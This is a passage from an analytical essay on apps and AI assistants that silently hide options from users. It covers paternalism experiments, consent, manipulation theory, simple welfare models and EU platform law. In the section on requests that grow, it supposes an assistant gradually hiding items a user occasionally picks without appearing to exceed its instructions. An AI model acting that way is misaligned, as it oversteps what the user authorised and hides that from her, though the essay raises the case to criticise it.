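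Interference might also be justified if everyone would accept a rule permitting it, were they suitably informed. In his encyclopedia entry, Dworkin mentions compulsory seat belts, which people might accept because they know they give too little weight to future benefits. Would they also accept a rule that lets apps silently hide whatever a user never picks? Someone choosing the rule wouldn't know whether she would be tempted by the clip, indifferent to it or saving it for later. If the app had to ask first, she would have to answer a question, but she would get the same relief if she was tempted and be protected if she wasn't. She would have reason to prefer silent hiding only if the question were a great nuisance or if people who needed the hiding tended to refuse it.

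### How people set menus for others

Anyone who designs an app that hides options for its users' good has to decide what is good for them. Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2020), in *What Motivates Paternalism?*, studied how people make such decisions. In their Cologne laboratory experiment, 303 "choice architects" set menus for strangers, called "choosers". One menu had three options: €15 in six months; €3 that day and €10 in six months; or €5 that day and €1 in six months. Architects could remove one or two of these options. They could also leave an option in place and advise against it with a red asterisk or a written message, so they did not have to remove an option just to express an opinion. Their own pay did not depend on what they removed.

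The architects removed the least patient option 32.7% of the time, the middle one 11.6% of the time and the most patient one 5.1% of the time. About 38% of them never removed anything. In 65% of the rounds where architects restricted a menu, they said the smaller menu was better for the chooser, and in about a quarter they said it was worse. One explained, "I wanted to protect him from himself."

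The architects don't seem to have been correcting for present bias. In some rounds, Ambuehl and colleagues delayed every payment by a week, so that no option offered money immediately. The architects expected choosers to be more patient in these rounds but restricted their options no less. They did pay some attention to what choosers wanted, since they were stricter with people who called themselves impatient and often regretted their decisions than with people who were impatient and happy about it.

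Ambuehl and colleagues also compared the restrictions with the architects' own choices and found that the most patient architects were the strictest. Among those who ever removed anything, the most patient fifth let choosers take about €1 less on the day than the least patient fifth did. The architects seem to have been holding other people to their own ideals. If they had been removing options that they wished they could resist themselves, we would expect the least patient to have been the strictest. They also tended to assume, wrongly, that others would choose much as they did.

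As a result, some architects misjudged how many people they were constraining. Among architects who ever removed an option, 29.5% of the most patient quarter underestimated how often their restrictions would change what a chooser got, compared with 9% of the least patient quarter. On average, though, the menus these architects set would have changed the outcome for only 5.6% of choosers. The other choosers would have lost either nothing or only options they would not have picked.

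Those choosers each ranked all three options without knowing which were available, and then received the highest-ranked one that was. Removing an option therefore couldn't spare them the effort of resisting it, as it would for a self-control type. Ambuehl and colleagues designed the experiment this way to study people's views about outcomes alone, so it can't show whether people would remove an option to spare someone that effort.

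The results still give some reason to distrust a designer's sense of what users would want. A designer who reads every evening may think clips are bad for everyone, and may also overestimate how many people agree. She might still not hide anything. When Ambuehl and colleagues made architects choose a single option for a chooser, those who never removed options picked much the same ones as those who did, but the two groups differed in whether they were willing to impose their view. Unlike the architects in Cologne, professional designers work in teams, have data about their users and answer to a company that needs revenue.

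The experiment provides no evidence about AI systems, which have no savings habits of their own to impose on others. A system might still acquire ideals from its developers or training data, but that would need a separate test. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does report a mistake that resembles those of the architects. Its system, which infers people's motives from records of their computer use, concluded that one participant's cooking with friends was in tension with his research and treated this as a problem. He agreed about the tension but not that it was bad for him, though he briefly wondered, "Is my life in disarray because I cook too much?" Zhao and colleagues take the case as a warning about paternalism, but it doesn't show where the system's standard came from.

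### Users who will not ask

The best argument for letting an assistant hide options without being asked is that some people who would benefit will never ask. In an example that Sugden takes from *Nudge*, Tom is on a diet and accepts an invitation to a business dinner, expecting to stop at one glass of wine. Then the host orders a second bottle and the waiter brings the dessert cart. Tom saw no need for protection, so he didn't arrange any. Ek and Samahita likewise concluded that paying too little to have distracting videos removed is a more serious problem than paying too much. An app that hides options only on request may miss the users who most underestimate their temptations.

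An assistant may also notice things that its user hasn't put into words. One participant told Zhao and colleagues that a therapist would have needed several meetings to reach a conclusion their system had drawn about her. They also built Dawn, an assistant that used such conclusions to suggest ways of helping with people's tasks. Twelve people let Dawn observe their computer use for at least four days and then rated its suggestions. For addressing their underlying needs, they gave Dawn's suggestions an average of 4.60 and suggestions based only on the task 3.84, where 4 meant "moderately". They found the two kinds equally useful in the short term.

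But Dawn proposed these actions to the participants, who could judge each one. The study therefore supports letting an assistant propose actions first, but not letting it act without telling anyone. Zhao and colleagues suggest letting users edit the proposals.

Proposing to hide an option can achieve most of what hiding it silently is meant to achieve. A proposal reaches users who would never have opened the settings page, and their answers distinguish those who want the option hidden from those who want to keep it, even when their logs look the same. In Toussaert's experiment, hiding the story from everyone who left it unread would have pleased about as many people as it displeased, whereas asking them first would have given both groups what they wanted.

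Some users would still refuse the proposal because they underestimate how hard the clip is to resist. This is more likely for someone like Tom, who has yet to face the dessert cart, than for a user who has already passed over the clip on sixty evenings. But even she may not have noticed the effort if she has had nothing to compare it with. The assistant could offer her a week without clips and then ask again, so that she could compare the two from experience. If she refuses the trial as well, hiding the clip anyway would go against a preference she has expressed twice.

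The wording of the proposal matters too. Sugden's complaint about "Many people believe" applies equally to an assistant that congratulates the user on resisting sixty times and offers to end the struggle, because this wording assumes that she has been struggling. To be neutral, the assistant would say only that she hasn't opened the clip and ask whether she wants to keep it, with both answers equally easy to give. Otherwise it may lead her to consent when it is supposed to be checking whether she does.

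### When she takes the request back

Suppose she did ask the app on Sunday to hide clips, and on Tuesday evening she tells it to bring them back. The app now has two conflicting instructions from the same person.

The classic example of binding oneself is Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens sing without being lured to his death. He had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to tie him tighter if he begged for release. The political theorist Jon Elster, who made the story a standard reference in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), describes binding oneself as making one decision now to make another more likely later. By that description, a self-control type who asks for the clip to be hidden isn't binding herself, because she would read the article anyway. She is more like the crew, who had wax in their ears and so had no song to resist.

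A self-control type therefore has little reason to change her mind on Tuesday. If she asks for the clip back, that is new evidence that she may be too tired to read, or may always have been less certain to resist the clip than it seemed from the log. Either way, it is no longer safe to assume that hiding the clip leaves her picks unchanged.

The conflict is sharper for a user who would give in. The case for her Sunday request is that she made it for evenings like this one, knowing she would want the clip, and it can't protect her if the app drops it as soon as she objects. The case for her Tuesday request is that she may have learned something since Sunday, such as how badly the day would go, and she is the one who has to spend the evening without the clip. The app can't distinguish a good reason from mere temptation, because she taps the same button in both cases.

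Psychiatry has a more serious version of this problem. In a psychiatric advance directive, a person who has periods of severe mental illness states, while she is well, how she wants to be treated when she is ill. Some directives, often called Ulysses contracts, ask doctors to treat her even if she refuses at the time. Supporters argue that the later refusal comes from the illness and that she predicted it herself. Critics answer that someone who is ill can still have good reasons to refuse, such as having learned since signing what the treatment is like. They also worry that doctors will use her signature as a reason to stop listening to her.

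The case for doctors following such a directive rests largely on the patient having lost the capacity to decide. A user tempted by a clip hasn't lost that capacity, and much less is at stake. A simple request to hide clips therefore doesn't give an app the same justification for flatly refusing when the user later asks to see one.

It would have a better claim if she had also decided on Sunday what should happen when she changes her mind. Gamblers who press the panic button agree in advance to a lock that lasts for a fixed period, even if they change their minds. The reading app could let her choose whether she can get clips back at once, after ten minutes, or only on the following Sunday. A ten-minute delay would stop some impulses and would barely inconvenience her on an evening when she had a good reason. Waiting until Sunday would suit someone who knows that ten minutes won't be enough.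 In either case, the app would be following terms she had set.

### Requests that grow

A request can also come to cover more than the user meant. Suppose she asks the app to hide clips that start by themselves. The app soon hides clips she has to start, because she doesn't pick those either, then videos inside news reports, then photo essays that hold people's attention similarly. Each step plausibly extends the one before. But if each step independently had a 90% chance of matching what she wanted, the chance that five such steps all did would be about 59% (0.9⁵).

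*Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) describes a similar problem with consent to the use of personal data. A voice actor may agree to let a company use his recordings for audiobooks, but the same model could later imitate him giving financial advice. He could not have foreseen every use when he agreed. He also can't easily withdraw, because removing the influence of his voice from a trained model is difficult and expensive. Hiding is easier to undo, since the app can show the clip again. But in both cases, an agreement about something a person could picture later covers things they couldn't.

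Pistilli and Trevelin note that European data protection law requires consent for each separate purpose and lets people withdraw it at any time. The reading app could apply the same principle by making a new proposal for each new kind of item it would hide. This matters most when the app moves from things she never picks to things she picks occasionally. If she opens a photo essay once a fortnight, hiding photo essays will change what she reads, so the argument that her picks stay the same no longer applies. An assistant that started from a broad goal, such as helping her read more, could end up hiding things she occasionally picks without ever appearing to exceed its instructions.

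A user's request to hide something can also outlast the circumstances that led her to make it. One participant in the study by Zhao and colleagues said that several of the system's conclusions described her during spring break, when it had observed her, but didn't fit how she saw herself in general. Similarly, a user who asks the app to hide clips during her exams may no longer want them hidden in July. If the app lets her set an end date when she makes the request, it can ask her again once the exams are over.

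## Transparency and reversibility, and what they cost

A user can set an end date for hiding, or ask for it to stop, only if she knows about it. Her ignorance matters more here than with most design choices, because mistakes are harder to detect. If a company moves a button to a bad place, it notices that people press it less often. But a user keeps reading the article when the reading app hides a clip she never picks, so the log doesn't show whether the app has helped or harmed her.

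Hiding that serves the company leaves no trace either. Suppose the app sells a yearly subscription for $60 and a monthly pass for $8. The user has renewed her subscription three times and never picked the pass, so the app stops showing it to her. In a year when she reads only in August and September, two monthly passes would save her $44. If she doesn't know about the pass and renews as usual, her fourth renewal looks like satisfaction in the log. The company can truthfully describe both decisions as leaving out things she never picks.

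### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) argue in *Technology, Autonomy, and Manipulation* that manipulation is hidden influence. Someone who persuades you openly gives you reasons, and someone who coerces you openly leaves you no acceptable alternative. A manipulator influences your decision without your noticing, usually by exploiting a weakness in how you decide. *Self++* (Piumsomboon, 2026), a design framework for AI assistance, summarizes manipulation in this sense as influence that its targets cannot easily become aware of.

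The monthly pass fits this account well, because the company influences the user's renewal in a way she can't see and relies on her habit of deciding from what is on the screen. Hiding the clip fits less well. It relies on the same habit, but it doesn't change what she picks, and it relieves a weakness instead of exploiting one. It still influences how she decides, since she used to weigh two options each evening and now weighs one. Silently hiding the clip is therefore a borderline case on this account, and much depends on why the company doesn't tell her. If she would be glad to lose the clip, she presumably wouldn't mind being told that it has gone. The only reason for silence that concerns her welfare is that telling her might bring the temptation back.

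In *(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless*, Michael Klenk (2022) argues that manipulation need not be hidden. People often recognise a guilt trip while it is working on them, and most of us would still call it manipulation. In Klenk's view, manipulators are careless in the sense that they want an influence that works and don't care whether it helps the other person see her reasons. If he is right, a company can't clear itself of manipulation by announcing what it hides. An app that dropped the monthly pass and mentioned this on a help page would still have chosen its method for the revenue. Applying Klenk's account would require knowing why the company chose the design, which no notice to the user can establish, whereas applying Susser and colleagues' account would require checking what the user is able to find out.

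Piumsomboon also draws on the philosopher Robert Noggle, who describes three forms manipulation may take: bypassing a person's reasoning, tricking her into a mistaken state of mind, and putting pressure on her that is hard to resist. Piumsomboon argues that transparency guards against trickery and that a right to refuse or reverse guards against pressure. Silent hiding puts no pressure on anyone, but it can mislead, as when a reader concludes that the publisher has dropped its foreign reports. For the reading app's user, reversibility instead limits the damage if the app has guessed wrong about her.

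### Four levels of disclosure

The app could tell her nothing, tell her that it filters her feed, tell her which categories it leaves out, or list the hidden items.

A notice that the feed leaves out things she rarely opens hardly tempts her, since it doesn't mention clips. It also keeps her from concluding that the publisher has dropped whatever is missing. But the notice would be true of nearly every feed, and she can't tell from it whether the app has hidden a clip, a subscription offer or the number of a crisis line.

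Naming the hidden categories lets her notice more of what was hidden. In a list like "clips that start by themselves, quizzes, subscription offers", the last entry stands out. But this works only if the categories are narrow enough, and it is the company that chooses them. It could put the monthly pass under "promotions", which many people would be happy to hide.

A list of the hidden items lets her check everything, but a page of titles and pictures is almost the original menu. If seeing the title of tonight's clip makes it as tempting as before, and she can still open it, her menu is worth 5 again and hiding the clip no longer helps her.

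| What the app tells her | What she can find out | What happens to the temptation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing, unless she happens to search | It stays away |
| That it filters her feed | That an item's absence proves little | It stays away |
| Which categories it leaves out | Whether a kind of thing she cares about is missing | A little may return, if the word "clips" brings them to mind |
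| Which items it leaves out | Any item she would have wanted | All of it may return |

The timing helps with the last row. The app can name the categories on the evening screen and keep the list of items on a settings page, where she can read it on Sunday. According to Gul and Pesendorfer, looking at the list then does her no harm, because temptation affects her only when she picks. If Noor is right, the list tempts her on Sunday too, though less. Restored temptation justifies leaving out the names of tempting items, but not other names. A monthly pass isn't tempting, so the app could name it on any evening without making her worse off.

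The explanations that platforms already give don't help much. Wu and colleagues note that Facebook and TikTok attach "Why you see this" explanations to their recommendations, but that these cover only broad categories of data. The researchers' mock-up adds a coloured icon to each item to show which kind of data contributed most to it, but this wouldn't explain hidden items because users don't see them.

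### Whether disclosure weakens the effect

A common worry about disclosure is that an influence stops working once people know about it. Most experiments on this question test defaults, the answers people get if they don't change anything. In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged*, Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015) had people complete a hypothetical directive for their end-of-life medical care, with one answer already selected. They told some participants about the default beforehand and others afterwards, when they could revise their answers. The default still influenced the answers.

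Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues (2018) ran a laboratory experiment with real money in which a default amount raised people's contributions to reducing carbon emissions (*Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?*). They told some participants that the default might influence them, others what it was for, and a further group both. None of these messages significantly changed the default's effect. Kroese, Marchiori and de Ridder (2016) found that healthy snacks at Dutch railway stations sold better beside the till, with or without a sign explaining why they were there (*Nudging Healthy Food Choices*).

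Michaelsen (2024) reviews this research in *Transparency and Nudging* and criticises its methods. If people don't read a notice, or don't take it in, the experiment has compared two groups who knew equally little. A difference that isn't statistically significant may also be large enough to matter.

These experiments measure the wrong thing for the self-control type, though, because they test whether a disclosed influence still changes what people do, and hiding the clip never changed what she did. If the app told her about the clip, she could keep reading every article as before and still lose the whole benefit.

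The experiments on paying for removal are better evidence here. Toussaert's subjects knew about the story, and Raio and Glimcher's dieters knew which snack they were bidding to avoid, yet many of them offered money. So people can value having an option removed even when they know what it is. But they were paying to put the option out of reach, or nearly so, whereas a user who is told that an app has hidden a clip may be able to open it with one tap.

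### The price of a way back

Gul and Pesendorfer's formula doesn't cover a clip that the user can get back with some trouble, so we have to add an assumption. We assume that an option she can still reach tempts her, but less so the harder it is to reach.

Suppose an extra step lowers the clip's temptation utility by k, from 6 to 6 − k. She still picks the article, which has a temptation utility of 1 itself, so her menu is worth

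11 − max(6 − k, 1) = 5 + min(k, 5)

With the clip in full view the menu was worth 5, so hiding it behind an extra step that lowers its pull by k gains her min(k, 5). A button that brings the clip back with one tap is a very small obstacle. If it lowers the pull by 0.5, she gets a tenth of the 5 she would gain from complete removal. If she has to wait a day, she gets nothing from the clip this evening, and k might be 4.5, which gives her nine-tenths of that gain. Nobody has measured k for a real app, so these values only illustrate the trade-off.

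Being able to undo the hiding also protects her on evenings when she wants the clip. Suppose she is too tired to read on one evening in twenty and loses 6 if the clip isn't there. A one-tap undo reduces that loss to the bother of the tap, say 0.2, and an undo with a ten-minute wait might reduce it to 1. A day's wait brings the clip too late, so she loses the full 6. If she loses c to temptation on each of the other evenings, her average gain is 0.95 × min(k, c) minus 0.05 × what she loses on a tired evening.

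| Way back to the clip | k | Loss on a tired evening | Average gain if c = 5 | Average gain if c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tap | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| Ten-minute wait | 2 | 1 | 1.85 | 0.14 |
| One-day wait | 4.5 | 6 | 3.98 | −0.11 |
| None | 5 or more | 6 | 4.45 | −0.11 |

Strongly tempted users do best when they can't restore a hidden option, while barely tempted users do best when they can restore it with one tap. An app can't distinguish the two groups from a log alone. With these numbers, complete removal would do more good than a one-tap undo even if only 7% of users were strongly tempted, because they gain much more from it than the others lose. A company that cared only about average welfare could therefore argue for complete removal.

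Complete removal helps even the strongly tempted user only if she loses little on the evenings when she needs the option. If that loss were 100, complete removal would leave her worse off by 0.25 an evening on average, while the one-tap undo would still leave her better off by 0.47. The company could avoid the trade-off by letting each user choose her delay.

The assumption that the clip tempts her in proportion to how easily she can reach it could be wrong in either direction. If she forgets about the clip once it leaves the screen, even a one-tap undo on a settings page might keep nearly all the benefit of hiding it. But then she will also forget the undo when she needs it, so it will hardly protect her. Or a lock might make the clip more attractive. If a label saying that the app has hidden the clip for her own good raised its temptation utility by 1, her menu would be worth 4, less than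 if the app had left the clip alone. The clip's sum would also equal the article's, so she would be on the verge of watching it.

### Phone limits that people could postpone

The best evidence that a restriction can work even when people can get out of it comes from *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022). The researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones and let some of them set daily time limits for their apps. They randomly varied what happened when these participants reached a limit. Some could postpone it immediately, others had to wait 2, 5 or 20 minutes for more time, and others could not postpone it at all.

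Nobody paid participants to set limits, but over twelve weeks those who could set them spent 22 minutes less a day on social media, YouTube and web browsers, a drop of about 16%. This figure is an average across all versions of the limits, so it doesn't isolate the effect of each extra minute of waiting. The result shows that people will use restrictions they could partly escape, and that these restrictions still have an effect.

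The 22-minute effect consists of changed behaviour. People who had been giving in gave in less, which we would also expect from present bias. A participant who always closed the app on time, but found it hard, would add nothing to the effect even if the limit made her evenings much easier. So the experiment supports reversible limits for users who give in, but provides little evidence about the self-control type.

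### Whether she can bring it back at all

If the app has no undo button, the user can try to get the recommender to show the clip again by behaving differently, but perhaps nothing she does would work. *Recommendations and User Agency* (Dean, Rich and Recht, 2020) proposes a way to check. It covers recommenders that describe each user and each item by a list of numbers, combine the two lists to predict a rating, and show the items with the highest predictions. An item is *reachable* for a user if she could give some set of ratings that would make the system recommend it.

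Some items may fail this test without anyone intending it. Suppose the app scores each item for humour and for news, and a satirical report lies exactly halfway between a comedy and a news bulletin on both. Whatever weights the app gives the two scores for a particular user, the report's total will be the average of the other two totals, so it can never beat both. If the feed shows only the top item, a user can't make the report appear, however much they like satire.

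Dean, Rich and Recht's audit can run on a large system, and they demonstrated it on a collection of film ratings. It sets a minimum standard, because an item may be reachable in principle only through a series of ratings that no one would think of giving. They therefore also examine how much effort a user needs to steer her recommendations. To get a feed to show tempting clips again, she would probably have to watch some, which doesn't suit someone who only wants to know that she could watch one on a tired evening. An undo button would let her restore the option without first watching others like it.

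### Showing hidden options again

The app could also bring the clip back from time to time to collect fresh evidence. If it shows the clip in one session out of twenty, she resists it and gains nothing in that session, but gains 5 in each of the other nineteen. Her average gain falls from 5 to 4.75.

Sixty more exposures would take 1,200 evenings, more than three years, and would lower the upper bound on how often she wants the clip only from 5% to 2.5%. Showing the clip again is therefore a poor way to detect a rare want, though it is much better at detecting a large change. If she would now pick the clip half the time, the chance that she ignores it three times in a row is one in eight, so she will probably pick it at least once within sixty evenings.

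How often the app should show it depends on how much the clip tempts her and how fast she changes. Suppose the app shows the clip once every m evenings, which costs her c/m an evening on average. Suppose also that each evening there is a small chance h that her tastes change, after which the hiding costs her D an evening until the next showing reveals the change. She will wait m/2 evenings for that on average, so the expected cost of late discovery is hDm/2 an evening. The two costs together are smallest when

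m = √(2c / hD)

With c = 5, D = 4 and one change in a thousand evenings, the best interval is 50 evenings. If c is 0.2 instead, the best interval is 10 evenings. The app should therefore test less often whether she still resists an option if that option tempts her more.

When many options are hidden, it also matters whether they return together. Suppose the app has hidden forty equally tempting clips and brings each one back at random, independently of the others, on one evening in twenty. At least one of them will be on the screen on 87% of evenings (1 − 0.95⁴⁰). Since one is enough to restore the full temptation cost in Gul and Pesendorfer's formula, her average gain falls to about 0.64. It stays at 4.75 if all forty return on the same evening. Wu and colleagues suggest mixing a small share of items that aren't personalised into every tailored feed. This helps people discover more of what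 is available, but if any of those items tempted this user, it would be worse for her than showing them all on the same evening.

Showing the clip unannounced is also a bad idea if she asked the app to hide it or tends to give in, because watching it could mean either a change of mind or a lapse. Asking her on Sunday whether she wants clips back avoids the lapse and gives a clearer answer, though she has to remember what she is being offered.

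### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) contains three articles that bear on silent hiding. Article 25 forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or that otherwise impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. A user could invoke this article even if her picks stayed the same, since it concerns her ability to decide. But as EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) points out, the article covers only online platforms and exempts practices that fall under EU law on unfair commercial practices or data protection.

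According to the text in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, Article 27 requires platforms to set out the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, and to explain why they suggest certain information. Where a platform offers several ways of ordering its recommendations, users must be able to switch between them at any time, from the place where the recommendations appear. These duties amount to roughly the second of the four levels of disclosure, telling users that a filter exists. The law firm Freshfields notes that platforms need not describe every parameter. The duty to explain suggestions also doesn't require platforms to list what they left out.

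Article 38 also requires very large platforms and search engines to offer at least one version of each recommender system that isn't based on profiling. A user can switch to that version to avoid assistant-initiated hiding based on her record, but to get one clip back, she has to give up everything else the system has learned about her.

The European Data Protection Board advises platforms to present the versions equally, without nudging people towards the one that uses profiling (EDPB, 2025). In March 2026 the digital rights network EDRi filed a complaint with the Belgian regulator that accuses YouTube of violating all three articles (*Complaint Against Google Ireland Ltd*, 2026).

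The DSA covers AI assistants only in part. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, with extra duties that apply from January 2027 (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The Commission based this on ChatGPT's ability to search the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that most people use ChatGPT mainly for chat, which needn't involve a search, and that it is unclear whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function too.

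Even for searches, the three articles apply unevenly. Articles 25 and 27 address platforms, and Freshfields says that the duty to disclose parameters in the terms and conditions doesn't apply to search engines, but Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* lists transparency about recommender systems among the duties that come with the designation. Article 38 names very large search engines, so if ChatGPT used a person's history to leave brands out of its search results, OpenAI might have to offer a version that didn't use that history, provided the Commission treats the ranking as a recommender system. A small reading app that publishes only its own articles would probably fall outside all three provisions, because the DSA defines platforms as services that distribute their users' material.

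The proposed Digital Fairness Act would cover such an app. The Commission presented it on 11 November 2026, and the European Parliament and the member states have yet to agree on a text. Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026) reports that there is no timeline. The rules would apply twelve months after entry into force, so even with a quick agreement in 2027, companies would not have to follow them until 2028.

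Article 10 of the proposal would forbid traders from running interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers "or otherwise materially distort their economic ...", as William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) paraphrases it. The quoted part depends on what consumers do, much like the outcome test. So does the rule on misleading omissions, which, according to The Legal 500's *The EU Draft Digital Fairness Act* (2026), covers missing information that leads a consumer to make a different decision about a transaction. Hiding the monthly pass could fall under that rule, since the user renews when she would otherwise have bought the pass. A company that hid the clip could reply that she would have done the same anyway. That reply could fail, because Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*,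 note that the draft counts continuing to use a service as such a decision, so a user who stays but would have left the app had she known about the hiding has made a different decision.

The proposal also includes a form of user-initiated control: Article 17 would require companies whose products encourage compulsive or excessive use to let adults switch off certain features, including automatic play (The Legal 500's *Dark Patterns, Free Trials And Cancel Buttons* (2026)). The reading app's user could then stop the clip from starting by itself, though it might stay on her screen. Some members of the European Parliament object that this leaves the work to the user. In The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*, Kathleen Van Brempt complains of an off switch hidden in the settings, and her group wants addictive features to stay off until a user explicitly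 agrees to them. That default would help people who never open the settings. Because it would apply to everyone, a company wouldn't need to infer anything about individual users and would have no reason to keep the default secret.

Article 26 would let consumers choose whether an AI agent that buys things for them must confirm every purchase with them, only some, or none. William Fry's lawyers point out an exception. If the agent's provider is paid for proposing a contract or has a conflict of interest with the merchant, the agent must disclose this and ask for confirmation, whatever the consumer chose. This clause applies to what the agent proposes. If a merchant paid the provider to leave out a cheaper rival, the consumer might learn that the provider had a conflict of interest, but the clause as the lawyers describe it wouldn't require the agent to say which product was missing.

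Courts and authorities may be better placed than the user to find out how an app's inference about her changes her feed. Under Article 34, they could order a company to disclose evidence of how an online practice works, and The Legal 500 adds that a refusal could count against the company. A court could therefore ask a reading app to show a user's feed with and without the inference that she never picks the clip, a comparison she can't make herself.
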